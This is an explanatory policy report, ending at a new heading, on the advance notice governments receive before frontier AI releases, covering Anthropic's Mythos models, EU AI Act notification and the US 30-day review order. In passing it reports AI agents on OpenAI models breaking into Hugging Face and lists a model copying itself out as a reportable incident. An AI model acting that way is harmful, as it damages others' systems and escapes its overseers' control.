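# Advance notice governments receive before frontier AI model releases

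## What advance notice is and how governments came to receive it

In AI policy, advance notice is information about a frontier model that a government receives before the developer releases the model. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Officials want warning because such a model can bring new dangers. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and the engineers need time to make repairs. Lead time is the number of days between when officials first receive notice or access and when the model is released.

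No single law or office governs advance notice. The European Union requires developers to notify it when a training run passes the systemic-risk threshold, the amount of computation above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. British and American government testers evaluate some models before release, under agreements with the companies. Since June 2026 the US government has also invited developers to take part in a voluntary review, and some American states require reports, mostly after something has gone wrong. These arrangements developed separately within about three years and apply at different stages of a model's development and use.

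### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a convenient example to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the announcement, covers much of the model's history before anyone outside the company had heard of it.

A model starts with a training run. The developer passes a very large body of text through banks of processors and adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the text well. Further training turns the result into a usable assistant. The developer saves snapshots along the way, and some versions have no safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic calls its version without them "helpful only". The difference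 matters to testers because a model with safeguards may refuse tasks it is able to do.

In principle, officials could hear of a model before training begins, because a developer has to plan a large run and knows roughly how much computation it will take. But the developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do, so earlier notice can include less about its capabilities. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of strong general ability during training, and its tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, this skill came from general improvements that every other laboratory is also pursuing, without specialised cyber training. A notification based on the size of the run could therefore have reached the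 US government early but contained nothing about hacking.

The next stage was internal use, in which a developer's own staff work with a model, whether or not it is later released. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review beforehand, for the first time, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version widely on February 24, which was 42 days before the announcement.

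Governments see least while a model is used only inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin when a developer releases a system externally, and internal use gives outsiders no comparable signal. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists models besides Mythos Preview that developers appear to have used internally before public release, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It adds that a company could keep a model in-house indefinitely, perhaps to help design its successors. Such a model might also run with fewer safety constraints than a public one, although *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which raises this possibility, acknowledges that it is speculation because outsiders can observe so little. California now requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic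 risk from internal use, but the law does not specify what information about the models those summaries should contain, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

Outside groups usually test a model while its developer is already using it internally. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including "government organizations". They tested it for cyber risk, loss of human control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company official also told Nextgov (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026) that Anthropic had briefed senior people across the US government on the model's offensive and defensive abilities "prior to any external release". Those talks included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian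 networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the company had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks.

These accounts give no date for the briefings, so it is uncertain how far ahead of the model's release they took place. If they followed the start of internal use, the notice was six weeks at most and may have been much shorter. Officials who were not briefed could have learned of the model from the press about two weeks before its release, because Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post describing it.

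On April 7 Anthropic released the model only to trusted partners, organisations that receive a model before the public does, usually to strengthen their defences. Roughly 50 of them got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on testing and safeguards, did not require it. When it added about 150 organisations on June 2, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release.

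A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with filters that pass most risky questions on biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Vetted partners got Mythos 5. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quotes the company's head of product management for research as saying that confidence in the new guardrails was the reason for the timing. The public release came nine weeks after the earlier partner release, so any figure for lead time has to specify which release it counts to. Omitting this causes a good deal of confusion in the subject.

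### Models that a developer can call back

All the Claude models above are hosted, meaning that they run on servers the developer controls and users reach them through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can therefore change the safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model. Governments can also use this control to restrict access. By June 15, six days after the public release, the Trump administration had blocked foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos on security grounds (Semafor, *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials*, 2026). Anthropic described the measure as an export control directive to suspend all access to the two models. Before the end of the month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and let companies and agencies use Mythos again (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to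 companies after block*, 2026).

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, copy and run, and cannot recall the copies. People who have a copy can also remove its safeguards. Any measure that depends on controlling the model therefore has to happen within the lead time, whereas with a hosted model, officials can use the lead time to start work that they continue after release.

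### Four arrangements that go by one name

People use "notice", "pre-release review" and "vetting" loosely, and it matters a good deal which arrangement they mean, because each gives officials different powers.

In the strict sense, advance notice means that a developer tells a government that a model exists or is coming, and perhaps what it has found out about the model. Notice does not give the official who receives it the right to test the model or delay its release. The Mythos briefings were notice in this sense, regardless of what else the government later negotiated.

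Early access lets government testers use the model before release, so they can check the developer's account of it themselves. Under some agreements, they get versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The developer still decides when to release the model, and can do so even if the testers find something alarming.

Under a waiting period, a developer that has told the government about a model must wait a fixed time before releasing it. The developer must wait even if no official looks at the model, and may release it once the time has passed even if officials are unhappy.

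An approval requirement makes release unlawful until an authority agrees to it. A slow or understaffed office can therefore delay a release indefinitely, whereas under a waiting period the developer could go ahead once the period ended, even if the office had not responded.

Whether an arrangement is compulsory is a separate matter. A state can compel notice without claiming power over release, as the United States did in 2023, and a company can offer early access voluntarily. The categories also overlap in practice. In spring 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, which reported the objection, added that Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the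 administration's authority to limit distribution. The larger expansion went ahead about a month later, after what the company called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. No formal approval requirement existed, but Anthropic had federal contracts and a pending lawsuit against the Pentagon, and may have felt that it needed the government's consent.

### From voluntary promises to Mythos Preview

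In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) summarises. They promised to test the security of their systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing, and to share information about managing risks. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the companies had not committed to a common set of tests.

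President Biden made part of this mandatory on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of his *EO 14110* used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to have the Commerce Secretary require reports from companies that were developing very capable models or showed an intent to. The order provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report "ongoing or planned" training, how they protected the run and the resulting weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. Until official guidance existed, those results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence operations and self-replication.

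The order required developers to notify the government at the earliest possible point and update it regularly, but gave the government no power to delay anything. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. If it had still been in force for Mythos Preview, and the model's training passed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to give the government its results on software exploitation, the skill that caused the alarm.

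Britain instead pursued testing. On November 2, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers agreed that tests for dangerous capabilities should take place both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was invited to the summit but is not among the countries listed in that statement. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told reporters that companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology, though UKTN (2023) found it unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The Labour opposition promised a binding requirement for developers to submit new models for independent tests.

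Britain also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models. Its first task was to have tests ready for the models of 2024. The American safety institute, founded under Biden's order, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it CAISI. CAISI depends on developers to hand over their models.

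In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda agreeing to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement set no minimum number of days' notice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. They outlasted Biden's order, perhaps because they required so little, and after January 2025 they were the main federal arrangement for seeing a model early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two gaps in the memoranda, which left out other frontier developers and gave the public no view of the tests.

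Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court when Mythos Preview arrived. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos Preview, but it was not clear that the government was taking up the offer.

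Within a month the administration had changed course. In early May it was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role before models were released, and officials disagreed about how far the order should go. Some wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them, and a formal government review was also among the options, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Meanwhile, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department disclosed that it had renegotiated the two 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary 30-day window, followed on June 2.

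It is harder to trace what officials did with their first warning. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met with Wall Street leaders and urged them to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Ten days later the Treasury was still trying to get access itself, the Miami Herald reported in *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, and a White House official said any new technology would need a testing period first. Access would have helped the Treasury and the Energy Department identify where companies and local governments were exposed and how to help them prepare, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). That work is slow, and the time for it was limited. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Platformer in April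 that open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months. A briefing before release gives a government a few days of that time before the public learns of the model.

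## European Union notification when a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold

The EU's AI Act requires notice during training or even before it, much earlier than Anthropic's briefings about Mythos Preview. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any general-purpose model whose training has used or will use more than a set amount of computation. This obligation has applied since August 2, 2025, and carries no waiting period or approval requirement.

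### What the threshold measures

The systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that processors carry out during training. Article 51 of the Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model above the threshold has these capabilities, which are harder to measure than computation. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through secondary legislation.

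For now, training computation is the only trigger for notification, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it. If a model trained with less computation than the threshold turns out to match the most capable models, its developer does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission has to discover the model itself, or hear of it from its scientific panel of independent experts, and then designate it as a model with systemic risk.

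Developers have to count most of the computation that made the model more capable, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. When a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, a method called distillation, the parent's training does not count either. Distillation seems the most likely way for a strong model to stay under the threshold.

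The guidelines offer two ways to make the estimate. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed the developer achieves. The second method estimates C from the size of the model and its training data. For large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations.

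The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30% either way. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith may therefore have slightly passed the threshold without knowing it. For this reason, the Commission expects developers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use.

### When the two weeks begin

The consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires notification "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met".

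In practice, developers should nearly always know that a model will cross the threshold before it does. According to the Act's preamble, they can tell before training ends because they plan large runs in advance. The European Commission tells them to make the estimate even earlier, before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the notification period has already begun by the first day of training.

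A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and used at 40% of that speed, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a model would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days, which falls on the third day of training. A developer that counted its two weeks from the crossing would have until about day 17 to notify. If it notified then and released the model on day 150, the notification would precede the release by about 133 days.

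The law could allow notification as late as day 17, but only if the developer had not foreseen that the model would cross the threshold. A developer using this cluster would almost certainly foresee it, because a 90-day run would use about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, 31 times the threshold, and a company booking 100,000 chips for three months would know roughly how much computation it was planning. If the company settled its plans 30 days before training, its notification would be due 16 days before training began and 166 days before release.

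The long lead time comes from the size of the cluster and the assumed release date. Article 52 does not tie the two-week deadline to release. With a tenth as many chips, the model would cross the threshold on about day 29, and the developer would have until day 43 to notify. If a model unexpectedly crossed the threshold during final fine-tuning, a week before launch, the deadline would fall a week after launch. The requirement to notify "without delay" is meant to prevent this, but it is harder to enforce than a fixed date.

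### What the Commission learns from the notification

The notification comes early but contains very little. The European Commission asks for the estimated computation to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. The developer does not have to include test results, a planned release date or an account of what the model might do.

An official who received the notification in the worked example would learn that a company was training a model at about 31 times the threshold. Such notifications help with planning because they indicate which companies will have a model to release within the year and roughly how large it will be.

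A developer has to tell the Commission more if it disputes the classification than if it accepts it. Article 52 lets a developer argue in the notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite its size, but the developer carries the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and expected use of tools.

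A developer's best argument against the systemic-risk classification is probably that its model is no longer near the frontier. The standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations may have been impressive in 2023 but ordinary in 2026. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a dangerous model safe, because in its view the risk still exists and the developer still has to manage it.

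A developer that contests the classification must still meet its obligations while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the developer. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The developer of a model that the Commission designated on its own initiative can instead request a reassessment, but only with new reasons and at least six months after the designation.

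A developer that fails to notify at all risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model without it.

### Later versions of the same model

A developer does not normally have to notify the European Commission again when it improves a model. The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and counts everything the same developer later does to it as part of the same model. The Commission's guidelines do not spell out what this means for notification, but it seems clear that a new pre-training run requires a new notification and further training of an existing model does not. If Mythos 5 came from the same pre-training run as Mythos Preview, one notification would have covered both.

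This is a weakness if the purpose is to warn officials about capabilities. Developers substantially improve models after pre-training, so a later version could be much better at hacking than the one the Commission was notified about.

Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version, and must notify the Commission, if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model in the worked example, a third is about 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the original developer had to notify. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels.

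### The Code of Practice and its dates

Officials should learn about a model's capabilities from documents that the developer sends later. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, but it sets few dates. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted for the Commission, adds detail. Developers that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Those that do not must explain how they comply by other means to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and can expect more requests for information and model access.

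*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code and that Meta has not. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant chapter here.

That chapter requires two main documents. The safety and security framework describes how a company assesses and manages risk across its models. A signatory must have the framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the framework to the AI Office. The model report covers a single model. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report sets out the systemic risks the developer has identified, its analysis of them and the measures it has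 taken against them, and the AI Office should have the report before the model goes on the market.

Under the Code, a developer can submit its model report as late as the day it places the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith may submit an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the worked example, the Commission would hear of the model by day 17 and receive the framework by about day 52, unless the company already had one on file. The model report might not arrive until day 150, the day of public release, and the complete version could follow around day 171. The 133 days of lead time therefore apply to a number and the method used to calculate it. The guaranteed lead time for the information an official would need to prepare defences is close to zero.

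Developers can send more information than required, and send it sooner. The European Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, and some companies may well brief the AI Office months ahead. This cooperation is voluntary, as was Anthropic's briefing of American officials in the spring.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents start when a developer learns that its model was involved in one. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out. It has ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm to health, property or the environment. American state laws set different deadlines. These rules are not meant to give advance notice of releases, though an incident during internal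 testing could in principle alert officials to a model before its release.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI also filed one.

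### What the Commission can do with a warning

For the first year, the Commission could receive notifications but could not punish anyone for failing to send them. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

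Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the strongest of these powers on September 11, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about an open-weight model, although the Act does not exempt such models above the threshold.

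None of this lets the Commission hold a model back while officials examine it. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, and an evaluation takes time. Withdrawal and recall apply only to models already on the market. The power to restrict availability might cover a model that is about to launch, but the Commission has not publicly tried to use it that way.

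The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps formal powers for cases where dialogues do not suffice. According to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the supervision very cooperative until then.

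Staffing may limit the AI Office's powers as much as the law does. In July the office had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. A Pour Demain report recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

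Recent changes to the AI Act have not affected the notification duty. The European Commission's official text, consolidated to July 27, 2026, shows no amendment to Article 52. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for evaluations and fines, including how it will choose independent experts, and was closing its consultation on them in June, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

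### What is public, and who saw Mythos

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published this list, and no developer seems to have announced a notification for a named model. The AI Office certainly receives information from developers, but the public cannot tell which models they have notified it about or how long before release. The 133 days in the worked example is therefore calculated from the rules, with no real case to compare it against.

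It is also unknown whether Anthropic made a notification for the Mythos models. European officials' attempts to get access to the models, which took five months, are much better documented.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing that month because of the short notice. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had meanwhile offered access to its own model.

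After a meeting in San Francisco on May 29, Anthropic offered ENISA access. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access yet, and the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the American export directive of mid-June cut ENISA off. Since ENISA had no working access at the start of June, it more likely lost the prospect of access than existing access.

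On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came 156 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 93 days after vetted partners received Mythos 5, so the lead time relative to the partner release was about minus three months. Techzine reported that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

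OpenAI gave ENISA access sooner, within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Even this access appears to have come after the release.

The Next Web called the episode one of the first clear examples of the AI Act's system at work, and said Article 55 gives regulators the right to examine models. The right to demand access is actually in Article 92, and Article 55 lists developers' duties. Nothing public indicates that the Commission used its Article 92 power. Access to Mythos 5 came 39 days after that power took effect, so the threat of its use may have helped, but the Commission has not said whether it did. The model also went to ENISA, which works on cybersecurity, rather than to the AI Office, which receives the notifications and would have to order any recall.

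## The American 30-day review window

The European Commission learns early that a large model exists but may not learn what it can do until release day. By contrast, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, lets developers give federal agencies the model itself before release, but for at most 30 days and only if the model does well enough on a secret test of hacking ability.

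### Section 3 step by step

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through CISA. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The section does not name CAISI, although CAISI already has testing agreements with developers.

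The agencies' first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process that lets officials compare models' advanced cyber capabilities using standard tests. They also had to set the threshold at which a model qualifies for early review as what the order calls a "covered frontier model".

The American trigger is therefore based on what a model can do, while the EU's is based on computation, so a distilled model could stay under the EU's threshold and still exceed the American one. But officials need a working model to test, so this trigger cannot produce a warning in the first days of training. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it helped with biological weapons might never qualify.

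The NSA director then makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Read strictly, the order has the director set the threshold but gives nobody the job of deciding whether a particular model is above it. In practice the director presumably does both. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

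The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", under conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Developers and officials also choose those partners together. The order therefore creates a procedure for disputes like the one in the spring over Anthropic's partners, but no way to resolve them.

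"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could give the model to officials on Monday and to its partners on Friday and still comply. As written, section 3 provides early access without a waiting period, because it does not require the developer to wait for results or officials to produce any.

Section 3 ends by specifying that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it.

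The no-licensing clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those powers ten days later, when it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under the no-licensing clause.

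### Thirty days before which release

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which normally comes before public release. Most press reports instead describe the window as 30 days before public release, including WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

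Officials can get a model much earlier if the 30-day window counts back from its release to partners rather than its public release. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to partners on April 7 and Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 63 days later. If the order had already been in force and Anthropic had used the full window, counting back from the partner release would have given officials the model on March 8. That was 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely and 93 days before the public release. Counting back from the public release would have given officials the model on May 10, 33 days after the partner companies that the government was supposed to help protect.

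The total lead time depends mostly on how long the partner stage lasts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, spent only 13 days with approved partners before its public release on July 9. The table assumes the developer gives officials the full 30 days.

| Length of the partner stage | Total days before public release, under the order's text | Total days before public release, as most press reports describe it |
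|---|---|---|
| 63 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 93 | 30 |
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | 43 | 30 |
| No partner stage | 30 | 30 |

The last row is a guess about how officials would apply the order, because its wording assumes that a partner stage exists.

During the first 30 days, officials can test the model and secure the government's own systems, but the banks and software companies that own most of the vulnerable systems do not have the model yet. These companies can start working with it only in the partner stage, and the order sets no length for that stage. A developer under commercial pressure could cut the stage to a few days and still have cooperated fully.

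### From 90 days to 30

The administration started with a much longer window. In May, a leaked draft gave the government access up to 90 days before release. The Pentagon would have used the time to examine models with strong security capabilities, protect its own systems and alert other organisations to likely flaws, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Some developers asked for 14 days, while a group of Republican politicians wrote to Trump to demand government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems.

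The draft was probably voluntary, although reports disagree. WIRED described it as a requirement, but Fortune (2026) reported at the time that companies could submit models voluntarily and that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also described a voluntary framework.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives attending, but called the event off hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI chief who still advises Trump, had spoken to him since the previous evening. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had too, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Nextgov's sources said the event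 was called off because several chief executives could not attend. Both explanations may be true, but the administration later shortened the window, which suggests that the objections to the text mattered more than the absences.

The main complaint, WIRED reported, was that 90 days would be too burdensome in a fast-moving industry. A source also told Axios that allied governments wanted to run their own safety tests, and that companies might not be able to share a model with them during the American review. The British AISI, for example, could have had to wait three months for access.

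White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then revived the order. Executives at several of the largest developers helped by telling the administration that their models kept getting more powerful and that it could not delay a decision forever. Trump approved the 30-day version on the night of June 1, once he felt enough of the industry supported it, and aides finished the wording the next morning.

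WIRED called this a victory for Wiles, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the shorter window, the voluntary status and the restriction to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause against licensing.

The 30-day window falls between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 days the companies requested. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone worked out how long it takes to test a model or fix the flaws it finds. The number looks like a compromise rather than an official estimate of how much time defenders need.

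The cut probably took away the full 60 days of notice, though this is also hard to tell. WIRED's sources said that aides changed little apart from the length of the window, which suggests that the draft also counted back from partner release. If it counted back from public release instead, 30 days before partner release could give the government just as much notice as the draft did, as the Mythos dates show.

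### The framework finished in August

On August 3 a White House official said the administration had completed the framework by its deadline. The official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework the next day with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini was unsure whether the attendees saw a final version, since some of them talked about a further event.

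Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which leaves out open models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The NSA's classified threshold may supply a definition for cyber capabilities, but a developer without access to it has little basis for judging whether its model is covered. The wording could also cover risks in other areas, such as biology, for which the order requires no benchmark.

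During the 30 days, the framework would limit employees' access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. It is unclear from the account whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting government employees' access would be an ordinary precaution against leaks and would fit the order's provision on insider risk. If the limits apply to the developer's employees, the framework would be more ambitious, because it would restrict the company's internal use of its own model. That would burden a company whose engineers rely on the new model, and the company might respond by shortening the review.

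Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This helps testing, because an early version may lack abilities that the developer adds later, and its safeguards may be unfinished. But it gives officials less useful warning. A developer that submits a nearly finished model has probably set a launch date and promised the product to customers, so a serious finding would arrive when changes are hardest to make. Officials would also learn little about models that developers keep in-house for months. The order allows developers to ask about models "under development", and no public information shows how the framework reconciles that with the preference for late versions.

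Various officials will take part in the review, with no single office in charge. That may bring in more expertise, but it leaves developers with no obvious person to ask for a decision. It is also unclear who can become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments qualify. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with other governments among the unresolved issues.

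### The dispute over secrecy

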